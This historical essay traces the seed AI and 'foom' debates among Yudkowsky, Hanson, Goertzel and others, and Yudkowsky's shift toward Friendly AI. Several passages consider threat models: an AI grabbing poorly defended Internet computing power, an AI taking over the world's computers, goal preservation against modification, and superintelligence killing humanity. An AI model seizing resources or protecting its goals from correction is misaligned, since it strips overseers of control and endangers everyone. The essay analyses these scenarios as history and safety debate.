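Ben Goertzel was one of the few people in these discussions who had a large AI program under way. Goertzel (2001), in *The Webmind AI Engine*, says that between 1997 and 2000 he and his colleagues at Webmind Inc. produced a comprehensive software design for a "real AI" and wrote much of the code. By February 2002 he was building its successor, Novamente. In the SL4 thread on seed AI milestones, he distinguished three kinds of self-modification:

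- A human brain keeps its basic learning mechanisms fixed, but learns new high-level ways of thinking and learning.
- An "uber-brain" could also add new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct signals.
- A brain with complete control could rebuild itself at the molecular level and replace its neurons with something else entirely.

Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing weak from strong self-improvement. In the weak kind, a powerful outside process works on a growing store of material without becoming more powerful itself. Human culture is an example, because each generation's knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire but leaves the brain unchanged. In the strong kind, the process that makes the improvements also gets better. He classed the human brain's self-modification as weak, describing it as learning. He thought Goertzel's other two cases differed in whether a mind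 deliberately modified its cognitive content or its source code.

Human evolution and culture have both grown roughly exponentially, but Yudkowsky warned against forecasting the same for a seed AI. Its progress could be slower than exponential early on, before its own intelligence contributed much, and faster later.

Goertzel planned to start modestly, by having Novamente rewrite its "schema", the small programs that controlled its thinking, rather than its C++ source code. The schema would be written in a higher-level language called Sasha, after the late Extropian Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko, who had worked with him. A schema would at first run about a hundred times more slowly than the equivalent C++ program, and Goertzel hoped to reduce this to ten times. He thought the loss of speed was worth it to keep the complexity manageable. Leitl objected that a program trying to bootstrap itself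 needs more resources, not fewer. Atkins replied that the team could recover at least part of the speed later.

This experiment looks like learning under Yudkowsky's classification, since the bottom layer stays fixed. But Christian Szegedy, writing from the University of Bonn, doubted that anyone could make this distinction formally. Almost any reasonably complex computing system can in principle carry out the same computations as any other, so the differences are in efficiency, and it is extremely hard to prove a minimum running time for a given task. If he was right, Novamente's fixed C++ layer made it slower but did not in principle limit the ways of thinking it could adopt. The important question would then be whether its changes to schemas made it better at finding further changes.

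Goertzel had suggested that a mathematical treatment was possible, but a month later his *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (2002) gave "rough informal definitions" instead. He thought these could be formalized, but only by making arbitrary choices, and he was unsure how much this would add when nobody had yet proved or calculated anything with them. Szegedy's challenge so went unanswered, and the two men still had no agreed test of when a program had moved from learning to strong self-improvement.

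### Rival routes to superintelligence

If a seed AI was so hard to build, another route might have been easier, as Vinge had thought intelligence amplification would be. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky compared the routes by estimating when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress, assuming that none of the others came first. His guesses were:

- 2015 for adults with brains modified to make them more rational;
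- 2020 for AI, and also for devices that link a brain with a computer;
- 2030 for contributions from people whose brains had been modified in childhood;
- 2040 for uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer.

He did not explain how he got these dates, and AI does not come first in them. He preferred AI for a separate reason. He thought it was easier to invest in and speed up, and he wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnological weapons. The claim that AI was easier to speed up is plausible, since programmers can test a change to a program in minutes, while testing a change to a human brain requires medical technology, volunteers and, for children, years of waiting. But it assumes that money and effort can speed up the insights a seed AI needs as well as the programming.

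The one large advantage of uploading is that people could copy a brain accurately without understanding how it produces intelligence. For the same reason, the copy would not meet the requirement that a program be able to understand itself. It would run faster than a brain on a fast enough computer, but at first it would know no more about its own design than neuroscientists did.

Hans Moravec favored a more gradual path. In his 1999 book *Robot*, he expected four generations of general-purpose robots, about ten years apart, comparable in ability to a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and, around 2040, a human. Like the early steps of the *Plan*, each generation would be useful enough to pay for further work. But Moravec followed the order of evolution, with perception and movement first and human-like reasoning last. Yudkowsky argued in *Levels of Organization* that designers did not have to repeat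 that order, since even a primitive general intelligence could help build the rest of the system.

Leitl wanted to use evolution. An evolutionary program generates many variants of a design, keeps those that work best, and varies them again. In May 2000 Leitl cited circuits that had evolved on reconfigurable chips. They were full of feedback loops, much like brains, and were far more compact than human designs for the same tasks. He conceded that the method produced its results "in opaque fashion" and did not yet scale to very complex tasks. But in October he still saw no other way to get complex systems that were also adaptive and robust.

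In a 2001 exchange, another list member replied that evolutionary search was great for specialized modules but lousy at vaguely defined problems and very large search spaces. Neither side could point to an AI near the human level. Biological evolution had produced human intelligence, but it had far more time and many more trials than a computer could provide in 2001.

### The five arguments after large language models

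Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, acquired their abilities by another form of automatic search. A model is a network of numerical weights. During the main phase of training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the one that actually follows more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, developers usually train the model further on people's preferences and on problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers design the network's structure and the training procedure, but they don't write a module for grammar or causality.

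The amount of text can be vast. For MAI-Thinking-1, a model with a trillion weights, Microsoft crawled about 1.2 trillion web pages and kept 794 billion after filtering, according to its 2026 technical paper, quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about these models.

The success of language models counts most against the argument that no simple principle would suffice. Yudkowsky had rejected the idea that simple principles would be enough with a lot of hardware or with a lot of knowledge, and language models combine them with both. Their knowledge came from ordinary writing rather than from facts entered by hand, as in Cyc. In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky had allowed that neural networks, given enough computing power, could learn to solve any problem in which small changes led toward better results. Predicting text turned out to be such a problem, and a far more general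 one than he seems to have expected.

He may still have been right that a mind cannot be simple. A trained model is extremely complicated, but its complexity comes from the data and the training, so programmers don't have to design it. Goertzel came closer to anticipating this in June 2002, when he predicted that an AI would absorb many patterns of thought implicitly, through interaction in shared environments. The person he was answering asked what kind of algorithm could do that with "the record of human statements". Next-word prediction is at least a partial answer, although researchers disagree about how far models have learned to think and how far they only imitate the results of thinking.

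Interdependence has also become less of an obstacle, because training adjusts all the weights together, so nobody has to work out every interaction in advance. One of Yudkowsky's predictions about interdependence has held up rather well. Early language models could write stories, translate and answer questions, all badly, which is closer to his "complete but imbecilic mind" than to a polished module for one task.

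The programmers' lack of a sense for code matters much less if they don't write most of the mind. Language models also became useful programmers without a codic cortex. They learned to write code mainly from examples, the same way they learned English.

The question of computing power has narrowed but remains open. Developers can now predict fairly well how much a model's errors at predicting text will fall with more computing power and data. They have no comparable rule for how much computing power a program needs before it can keep redesigning itself, because fewer errors in predicting text don't translate directly into better ideas for a new architecture.

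The argument that a seed AI would have to understand itself has held up best. A language model can read the relatively short program that its developers used to train it, but its abilities lie in its weights, which have no comments to explain them. Researchers can explain only a small part of what the weights do, and the model has no built-in way to explain the rest. Developers can train a better successor without that knowledge, but a program meant to improve by understanding and rewriting its own design, as Elisson was, would still have to acquire it.

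## Could one self-improving program outrun the rest of the world?

AI research could accelerate without any one program pulling ahead. If every developer's systems improved at about the same pace and discoveries spread quickly, the whole world would advance together. Yudkowsky instead expected a single seed AI to outpace everyone else. Hanson thought a shared acceleration much more likely, and the two were still arguing about it ten years after the 1998 discussion.

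A fixed head start gives a developer a larger lead when progress is faster. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart. If their programs double in capability every year, the leader's program is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If they double every month, it is 64 times as capable. But if the rival can copy each of the leader's advances within a month, the leader's program is at most twice as capable. Whether one program outruns the rest therefore depends on how quickly others can copy its discoveries as well as how quickly it makes them.

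### Hanson's case for shared growth

In his opening comment on Vinge's paper, Hanson accepted that the next century would probably bring a wider variety of minds, including human minds copied into computers and running faster. He also thought spurts of economic growth were possible as such minds made the easiest modifications to themselves. When Vinge softened "unknowable" to "qualitatively less understandable", Hanson objected to little except the timing.

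Robin Hanson had his own forecast of explosive growth. An abstract in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* summarizes his June 1998 paper, which described two modes of economic growth: a familiar slow one, in which people's preference for having things now limits the returns on investment, and a fast one, in which only the world's wealth limits investment. Extrapolating from past trends, Hanson estimated that the switch might come in roughly another century and a half, though new technology could perhaps bring it sooner. By October he also had a model of machines that could replace human labor, and Yudkowsky quoted its abstract on the list. Growth rates in that model could easily rise tenfold or more. If the world economy normally grows by 4% a year, a tenfold rise would double output about every two years. But the model describes faster growth across a whole economy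 rather than one program outrunning the rest.

On 8 September Hanson explained why he expected growth to be shared. He used a six-year-old's idea of intelligence as how much someone knows and can do. By that measure, he argued, people were already vastly more intelligent than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years earlier, and much of that intelligence was in their social organization. It had grown because the whole world economy improved together, mostly by accumulating small improvements. Big, easy improvements were very rare, and he asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long stream of them in its own design.

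In a message in the selection by Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan said he had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747, yet a company could build one. In that sense, he thought, firms were already superintelligences.

Several of the invited commenters also doubted that one AI could get far by itself. Max More thought that a lone superintelligence, or even a few, would not speed up overall development by much. It would need money and the cooperation of others, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organizations. Anders Sandberg asked how small a group could be and still develop technology indefinitely without outside help. Because projects need specialists from many fields, he guessed that the minimum size was between a small nation and the entire world economy.

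Sandberg also argued that to dominate everyone else, the owner of one technology would need to be far enough ahead to prevent any competing technology, able to detect attempts to build one, and willing to use its power even against desperate opponents. He pointed out that the United States had been unable to control the development of nuclear weapons worldwide. Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, called it highly questionable that AIs would dominate every area of life that people cared about, since they might not compete with humans for the same resources. Bostrom leaned toward Yudkowsky's view and suspected that there might not be multiple independent, competing agents after the Singularity.

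### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky did not think economic history applied, because he saw nothing in it that improved itself as a seed AI would. On 10 September he expressed the difference as an equation, y' = P(y), where y is the program's level and y' is how fast it is rising. The rate of progress therefore depends on the progress already made. In the human case, the rate depended on evolution, which did not get better as brains did. He meant the equation only to show what was wrong with the other analogies, and added that he would bet all his worldly possessions that a real seed AI would not follow it.

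Hanson thought culture was a counterexample. Cultures can change themselves by changing what adults teach the young, so he called them "as 'self-enhancing' as you like". Yudkowsky answered that people's smartness had enriched culture but had never made them smarter. This distinction is real, but it doesn't settle which process grows faster. A culture can recruit more people and share their discoveries, while a program that improves itself in isolation has to make every discovery itself.

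They also disagreed about the historical evidence. Yudkowsky cited the rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe, as a sharp leap after ages of stability. Hanson replied that any such leap had been in the growth rate, not the level. The number of Cro-Magnons had not risen a hundredfold in a few years, so the episode gave little support to "AI gods in a few weeks". Yudkowsky objected that he was talking about intelligence, not population. Hanson's measures were easier to count, but a sudden jump in intelligence might take a long time to affect population or output.

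Hanson challenged the idea that a few big insights had produced most of the progress in AI. If half a dozen had, he wrote, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. This was very far from true, which suggested that the field depended on many little insights that took years to accumulate. He added that Lenat had drawn the same lesson from Eurisko.

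Yudkowsky wrote the page, giving each big insight one sentence. The insight for neural networks was to capture a pattern in many small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He pointed out that general relativity also fits in two sentences, though it takes years to understand. This meets the challenge about length but supports part of Hanson's point, because those years are spent learning the science that gives the two sentences their meaning. Yudkowsky agreed that this science consisted of many small insights, some medium ones and a few large ones. A seed AI could perhaps read most of them, but it would start with knowledge that the whole world had produced and that every rival could read too.

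The list member John Clark asked what would happen if progress needed a billion small insights but their rate of discovery increased astronomically. Hanson accepted that an AI might change faster than a culture, all else being equal, but said the question was how much faster.

It was also unclear in what sense the program would be ahead. On 17 September Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't know or care about rapid growth of the world economy, and that he expected a superintelligence with a billion times a human's raw power. Hanson replied that machines were already that much faster at arithmetic. He proposed measuring intelligence by the income a thinker could earn, since that reflects its ability to solve real problems. Income would be a good test of whether one program was outrunning the others, because its share of the world's income would rise. But a program that kept all its improvements to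 itself might earn almost nothing until it was already far ahead.

In *Professional intuitions*, a message of 25 September, Yudkowsky (1998) traced the dispute to their fields. He wrote that economists study limits, while AI programmers study systems that can rewrite their own code. He saw no reason why beings with the will and the technology to move fast should go slowly "just to obey some equation derived from agriculture". Hanson answered that anyone who argues for a rate of change has to introduce time into the argument.

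Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity would come between one hour and one year after someone had an AI of transhuman scientific ability. If it took an hour, rivals could not copy anything before it was over, but in a year they could do a great deal.

### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the question again in late 2008, in a series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects those posts in a book. "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden rise in ability.

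Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, and this help can run in a cycle. For example, a better computer helps engineers design a better chip-making machine, which then makes a better computer. When the cycles are short and each tool helps the next one a lot, a whole set of tools may improve very quickly. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement. Such storms usually run out soon, and he thought that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

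Hanson asked his readers to imagine they were venture capitalists considering a plan from a company called UberTool, which has found a promising set of tools and plans to improve them rapidly. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements for its own toolmakers, who use them to make further improvements. It continues until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince his readers that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. Yudkowsky replied that the tools would have to be as important as the invention of animal or human brains. He thought Hanson's list of great innovations set too low a standard by including farming.

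Hanson then described Douglas Engelbart, the American computer pioneer who had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that people could use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. He led a team that worked on this plan for years using its own tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco hypertext, email, video conferencing and the first mouse seen in public. Few others yet understood how useful computers could be for improving computer tools, so his head start was about as good as anyone could hope for.

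But Engelbart's team did not come close to displacing anyone. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. The new tools had not made its members radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Hanson thought most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that a large community of builders and users usually has to supply them. He asked why a small team of AI minds, or a single one, should succeed where UberTool would fail.

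This reasoning also counts against UberTool's secrecy. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* explains that most small innovations come from people who build and use things, not from research labs, so the more people use something, the more it tends to improve. A company that keeps its tools to itself avoids being copied but loses most of the people who would have improved them.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had never rewritten their users' minds. According to LessWrong's summary of his post, the mouse made people more productive but not much better at producing further productivity gains. An engineer with a mouse still had to find each improvement with the same brain, whereas a seed AI would rebuild its own mind.

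This difference between the cases is important, but it may not be enough. If Hanson was right that a mind also needs thousands of small insights, a program that rewrites itself would still have to find them, though it might do so faster. Engelbart's failure is also only one case. His team may have stopped because its funding ran out, and he had never planned to keep the results private or take over any industry. His ideas did spread, and the kind of mutual improvement he had in mind has since happened across a whole industry, as engineers all over the world have used computers to design better computers.

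### Where the arguments part

Yudkowsky's argument for one program taking a decisive lead has roughly these steps:

1. A few large insights account for most of the difference between a weak mind and a powerful one.
2. A program that finds one of them can rebuild itself and become better at finding the next.
3. It can do this without waiting for a factory, a market or the cooperation of other people.
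4. It gets far ahead before anyone else can make or copy the same discoveries.

Hanson started from a different view of progress:

1. Many small insights account for most improvement, and the easiest come first.
2. They come from a large community, so any one team or program finds only a few of them.
3. Each team therefore has to get most of its improvements from others, by trading or copying.
4. Others copy its own discoveries in turn, so everyone improves at about the same pace, even if that pace is accelerating.

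Hanson listed the size of the insights, which he called "lumpy design", among the factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Suppose a design depends on four crucial choices, and each team has an even chance of getting each one right. On average, one team in 16 gets all four right and another gets none, so the best team may be far ahead of the worst. If the design instead depends on 10,000 small choices with the same odds, nearly every team gets between 4,900 and 5,100 of them right, so the teams end up close together.

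Another factor on the list was how much information leaks between competitors. Hanson noted that life as we know it seems to have eliminated every trace of any other form of life on Earth, while the first farmers and industrialists gained much smaller advantages over their rivals. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people had come to share more standards.

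Yudkowsky accepted every factor Hanson had listed and added others. The most important was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world while Engelbart had not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea, and did not see why AIs would accumulate advantages any better than human teams with tools. Yudkowsky also pointed out that rivals can share a good design but not the same computer. An AI that took over all the poorly defended computing power on the Internet might then defend it against other AIs.

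The size of insights affects how easily they can be kept secret, but this doesn't consistently help either Yudkowsky's case or Hanson's. If each big insight fits in a sentence, as Yudkowsky held, one careless message could give it away. A rival would find it much harder to copy know-how that consists of thousands of details, as Hanson believed it did, but it would also be harder for anyone to build up a lead in the first place.

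Small insights also may not require many independent contributors. A program that could run a million copies of itself might supply its own community of builders and users. It would then have the specialists that Sandberg thought a self-sufficient group needed, and could keep their discoveries to itself. But the copies might share the same blind spots, and they would still depend on the outside world for chips, electricity and the results of physical experiments.

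The program would also start small, doing only a tiny fraction of the world's research. According to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a country with more than half of world output could stop trading with everyone else and still outgrow them. Suppose, for example, that an economy's annual growth rate is a tenth of its share of world output. A country with 60% of output grows by 6% a year while the rest of the world grows by 4%, so its share keeps rising. A country with 10% grows by only 1% while a united rest of the world grows by 9%, so it falls further behind. With its tiny share of research, a new seed AI could not get ahead through size alone. It would need a much better way of turning research into improvements, one that rivals could not copy.

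### The lead so far

The record of recent AI development favors Hanson. Epoch AI (2026), a research organization that tracks AI progress, counts 17 changes of the lead on its capabilities index from February 2024 through June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. Edwards and Emberson (2026) put open models, which anyone can download and run, about four months behind closed ones. If a small lead normally let a developer pull further ahead, the lead should have changed less often.

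These figures have limits even as a description of the present. A count of lead changes shows who was ahead but not by how much. The index also misses unreleased models until someone tests them and publishes the scores. The same measure would have missed UberTool until it entered the market.

The figures also come from a period when AI research still depended heavily on people. Researchers change employers, read each other's papers and try out each other's products, so discoveries leak in all the ways Hanson expected. A developer whose programs did all the research could close off many of these routes. It would need fewer employees who knew its secrets, and it might decide not to sell access to its best system.

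Yudkowsky can also reply that he never expected the lead to widen steadily. In September 1998 he wrote of "a long period while we add more computers and fiddle continuously with the code" before the decisive breakthrough. In December 2008 he argued that when a process capable of improving other processes is turned on itself, we should, in the words of LessWrong's summary, "either see it flatline, or FOOM". Frequent changes of the lead are compatible with both statements if no program has yet reached the breakthrough. But then his view implies no clear prediction about the years before the breakthrough, so the record can't count in its favor.

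The present gaps between developers can show how fast a breakthrough would have to be for one to outrun the rest. If several developers were within a few months of each other when AI first took over all of the research, a takeoff that lasted a year would give most of them time to follow. A takeoff that lasted an hour, the short end of Yudkowsky's estimate, would be over before a rival only seven weeks behind had noticed it.

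## How did a plan to build one quickly become a warning against building one?

If a takeoff could be over before any rival noticed it, the people who built the first seed AI would be deciding for everyone else. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky still wanted someone to build one as soon as possible, because he thought nanotechnology in Drexler's sense (machines that assemble things atom by atom) would otherwise destroy the world.

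The popular fear at the time was "grey goo", self-copying machines that escape control and consume everything. Yudkowsky thought deliberate military use was far more likely and far deadlier. He expected powerful organizations to develop nanotechnological weapons as fast as they could, try to keep the technology from everyone else, and use it immediately for blackmail or attack. He argued that nuclear weapons had built-in limitations, which helped explain why the Cold War never became a nuclear war, and that nanoweapons had no such limitations. He admitted that he found it hard to visualize how events would lead to war. He could also find no account of the stages the technology would go through, or of how long it would take to write the software for each. He therefore had little evidence for the danger on which he based his schedule.

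He based the deadline on his guesses at when each technology would arrive if nobody sped it up. He had given nanotechnology even odds of arriving by 2012, but moved that date to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He expected AI in 2020, so it had to arrive at least ten years early. He set a target of 2010 and preferred 2005, though he wrote that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020.

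The deadline also affected what Yudkowsky counted as success. His goal was at least one transhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and he defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System. He said billions of deaths would probably be at least a partial failure, but an AI that replaced humanity would not have been a complete one by this definition, because intelligent life would have survived. He wrote that we could not "afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity we got. He advised people who preferred uploading not to sabotage AI projects, since a fight between the two camps would delay both and make a nanotechnological war more likely.

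### An open project with an escape route

Yudkowsky wanted volunteers to develop the core of the AI as open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change, because he did not think a private team could work fast enough. Volunteers had developed the Linux operating system this way. He argued that each brilliant idea uses up more of a closed team's resources but attracts more programmers to an open project.

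Business would supply the money and most of the remaining labor. Yudkowsky believed information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest AI that made software cheaper to write would be worth a great deal. He also wanted a nonprofit institute to pay for the first prototype and, years later, to rent the supercomputers for the final program. He guessed the institute would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years. He was "extremely reluctant" to found it himself and advertised for someone with the charisma to telephone foundations and preside over dinners.

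The *Plan* also prepared for opposition. Ideally, rich supporters in Silicon Valley and open-source programmers would learn about the project while politicians and television producers did not, though Yudkowsky doubted that it could be kept from them. He suggested keeping copies of the work in several countries and being ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If a government banned AI research altogether, the volunteers could continue anonymously over encrypted connections. He had already dropped an earlier idea of running the seed AI on computers across the Internet, mainly because it would attract regulation and protest.

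Yudkowsky wrote that people might object to the Singularity because it contradicted their moral principles or because they had learned their reactions from *Star Trek*. He did not consider that they might have good reason to think a seed AI dangerous. Open source would also have let any group with enough computing power run its own version with its own goals. That would be a serious hazard if a seed AI's original goals determined what it did later, but he thought they would not.

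### A program that would look for its own purpose

The best-known proposal for controlling intelligent machines came from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots have built-in laws, the first of which forbids them to harm a human being. Yudkowsky rejected all such laws. In September 1998 he defended what he called the Prime Directive on the Extropians list: "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI." The novelist Damien Broderick asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary or illogical. When another list member, Michael Lorrey, suggested long-term rational self-interest as the one basic rule, Yudkowsky called this "slapping your own moral prejudices on the AI", since he wanted no basic rules at all, not even one to serve the truth.

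Part of Yudkowsky's case was about engineering. In a February 1999 message, he explained that programmers have to enforce an imposed goal with special code, then write more code to stop the AI from removing it. The goal could also conflict with the AI's own conclusions. He preferred goals that followed from what the AI knew, which programmers could protect just by explaining the reasons for them in more detail.

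But a program with no imposed goals needs some other reason to act. Yudkowsky's answer was the "interim goal system", which would allow an AI to make choices before it knew what was worth doing. His argument in that message went roughly like this:

1. Either at least one goal has a value other than zero, or none has. The program does not know the probability, p, that at least one has.
2. If no goal has any value, every choice is equally good, so this case gives no reason to prefer one choice to another.
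3. Suppose that if some goal does have value, option A is better than option B by an amount d. The expected advantage of A is then p × d, which is positive however small p is, as long as it is not zero.
4. The program can therefore act as if there were some worthwhile goal, G, without assuming that there is one.
5. It probably also has general rules such as "thinking about a goal helps to achieve it". These give it a first task, which is to think about G.

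If p is only 1% and d is 10, A still has an expected advantage of 0.1. The program would treat an instruction such as "make humans happy" as a clue about G. Yudkowsky expected it to conclude that human happiness probably had some value, though not necessarily the priority its programmers had intended.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky predicted that at some unknown level of intelligence, the AI would stop guessing and know what was worth doing. If it became certain that nothing was, its interim goals would collapse and it would do nothing more. He gave this outcome a "moderate probability" but did not worry about it, because if nothing mattered, he had no reason to change his plans.

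The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't specify G, and for every possible G that favors option A there may be another that favors B. A program can still acquire things that would help with almost any goal, such as knowledge and computing power. An AI could therefore follow this reasoning correctly and take over the world's computers to study the meaning of life.

The weakest premise is the last, that the AI will find out what is right and do it. Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that "questions of morality are questions of truth" and that truths were more stable in a superintelligence than lies. He thought there was an 85% chance that, beyond some level of intelligence, rational goals were certain to replace arbitrary ones. But even if there are moral truths and a superintelligence would discover them, it might not act on them. A chess program may work out which move would help its opponent most,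 but however powerful it is, it plays the move that its own scoring rule rates highest.

Yudkowsky later made the same criticism himself. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a series of autobiographical posts he wrote in September 2008 (reprinted on the website Read the Sequences), sets out the argument as he held it in 1997. He says he had thought of "should" as a pure essence that would bind any mind that derived it, and had assumed without noticing that whatever bound such a mind was also what people mean by "right". He adds that he had treated value as a kind of substance, of which a meaningless life contained none. The case he wanted to ignore would cancel out just as well if every outcome were worth 100, because it matters only that the outcomes are equal.

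The young Yudkowsky knew that a superintelligence might kill everyone. *Singularity Analysis* asks whether superintelligences would need our atoms and whether they would value humans, and concludes that if they needed the atoms and did not value the humans, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question, and the arguments changed from month to month. But he did not regard the danger as an objection to building one. As he reconstructed his reasoning in 2008, anyone who warned that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity must be claiming either that wiping out humanity was right or that nothing was right. If nothing was right, building it was no worse than not building it. He had overlooked the possibility that the AI would kill everyone even though it was wrong to do so.

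In early 1999, Bostrom proposed a safeguard that should not have required Yudkowsky to give up anything. He suggested giving superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value while leaving them free to think about morality. If there was an objective morality, they would discover it and change their values accordingly. If there was none, they would presumably keep the default, which would protect people in the case Yudkowsky had decided to ignore. Yudkowsky said he could be happy with this as an outcome of the debate, but he would still have preferred to get the same result through interim goals, because he feared that an imposed value might drive the AI insane.

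### Brown's tool

A different challenge came in late 1998 from Billy Brown, another member of the list. Brown agreed that humans could not impose durable constraints on a self-modifying system as complex as a seed AI. To him, this raised the question of why anyone should build one. He proposed keeping the approach of *Coding a Transhuman AI* but making three changes:

- The program would have one goal at a time and would stop running when it had achieved it.
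- It would have no module for thinking about its own thoughts.
- It could write and modify other programs but could not rewrite itself while it was running.

Brown thought the result would be "a very powerful tool, rather than a sentient being". It would improve more slowly than a seed AI, but people could build it sooner. They could then use it to help enhance human intelligence, perhaps early enough to avoid an AI takeover.

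Yudkowsky replied that someone would eventually build the self-improving kind, so it mattered who did it and when. He also doubted that a tool could do without the features Brown wanted to remove. A program has to break a large problem into smaller ones, so it needs to set its own goals. Its modules have to exchange information about each other, which is close to thinking about itself. He pointed out that Eurisko would have collapsed without the ability to monitor and improve its own heuristics. In any case, he trusted an AI more than he trusted any human to decide what to do with such power.

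The technical objections are good, and they apply to safety as well as usefulness. A program that can't rewrite itself can still write a better program, which can write a third, so self-improvement could continue through its successors unless people checked each one. Brown's first rule would not make the program safe either. In 2001 Yudkowsky himself mentioned the example of an AI that turns the whole Solar System into computing equipment to solve one mathematical problem, killing everyone before it finds the answer and stops.

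His reply that someone would build the other kind anyway is less convincing. It is a reason to prepare for a seed AI, but Brown's tool was meant as preparation, and a slower program would give people more time to notice a mistake. The argument favors building a seed AI first only if the builders can make theirs turn out better than a rival's. In 1998, Yudkowsky expected any sufficiently intelligent AI to arrive at the right goals. If so, it hardly mattered who built one first, except that building it sooner left less time for a nanotechnological war.

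### What if life has no meaning?

When the Singularity Institute began in July 2000, with Brian Atkins as its first funder, a private team replaced the planned open-source project. Fewer people would therefore be able to run the program with goals of their own, a safety consequence that Yudkowsky did not mention.

His doubts about those goals began with what he took to be a minor flaw. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls wondering whether some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. By his own argument, nothing would be right or wrong in that case, so there was no need to respect their wishes. But those people would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their preference, and the dispute could delay the Singularity even if life did have meaning, which was the case he cared about. He also thought of Atkins, who was paying for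 the work and would probably rather not die. So he began to consider how to give an AI a fallback morality.

In a September 2000 message that confirms the outline of this story, Yudkowsky wrote that he now believed, unlike two years earlier, that programmers could give an AI default goals in case there was no "meaning of life". Bostrom had suggested something close to this nineteen months before. The interim goals were still part of the design, and Yudkowsky had already weakened their connection with morality. In March 1999, he had explained that the AI only needed to assume that one option was "most correct", and that readers could add "to the AI" if they wished. With that addition, an AI could find the most correct option even if that option wasn't good for anyone else.

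In June 2001 the Institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length treatment of the problem that used "Friendly" for an AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. An AI's benevolence was now a matter of design. *Creating Friendly AI* describes the goal structure a benevolent AI would need. It also argues that selfishness is an evolved trait, so programmers should not expect it in an AI just because humans have it, though this does not mean an AI would be kind by default.

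*Creating Friendly AI* keeps the engineering part of the old case against Asimov's laws. It argues that a safeguard that depends on the AI's limited intelligence or false beliefs may work for a while, but will fail once the AI has improved itself enough. Programmers should also assume that they cannot constrain the AI by force. They therefore have to give it goals it will keep even when it can change them.

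Yudkowsky wanted those goals to capture underlying aims rather than list instructions for every situation. He imagined a planet where two parties fight bitterly over whether to drive on the left or the right, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would need the aim of reducing accidents, and would then find out which side was safer. The same method could correct some of the programmers' mistakes. A perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if one programmer had misunderstood what that was, and a "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them had.

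The design is demanding because the AI has to respect what its programmers meant, including their wish that it not depend on them too much, and also recognize when they were wrong. If it learns their purpose incorrectly, it may also learn the wrong standard for correcting the mistake. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI that fully understood human judgments about friendliness would make many compromises unnecessary. But an AI could understand a judgment without acting on it, so the design would have to connect the two. Programmers could now at least work on the problem, which they could not do while he expected the AI to solve it for them.

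A later page on Yudkowsky's website explains why he thinks an AI might keep its goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, Yudkowsky writes, because he does not want to kill people now and knows that he would after taking it. A program that could predict the effects of its own changes would similarly tend to avoid any that altered what it wanted. But this would preserve bad goals as well as good ones, since a program that wanted something harmful would have no reason to make itself kind. In 1998 Yudkowsky had counted on growing intelligence to get rid of arbitrary goals, but by this argument it would protect them.

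### From a contingency plan to a halt

*Creating Friendly AI* did not immediately change the Institute's plan to build a seed AI. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky recalls that in 2001 he regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". This let him give up his earlier belief gradually, admitting first a 10% chance that he had been wrong and then a 20% chance, so no single moment forced him to reconsider his strategy. He still meant to start coding as soon as the Institute had enough money, and he repeated his old arguments against government control of technology. The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* supports his account, since its headings mark regulation and "relinquishment", or deliberately giving up a technology, with minus signs.

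Yudkowsky's 2008 posts are recollections, and in one he warns that memory is fallible and that he finds his old writings too painful to reread. The posts are not entirely fair to his younger self. He says he had assumed until then that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous, but in 1998 he had considered that a superintelligence might use humanity for spare atoms. He mistakenly thought this could happen only if it was morally right, or if nothing was morally right.

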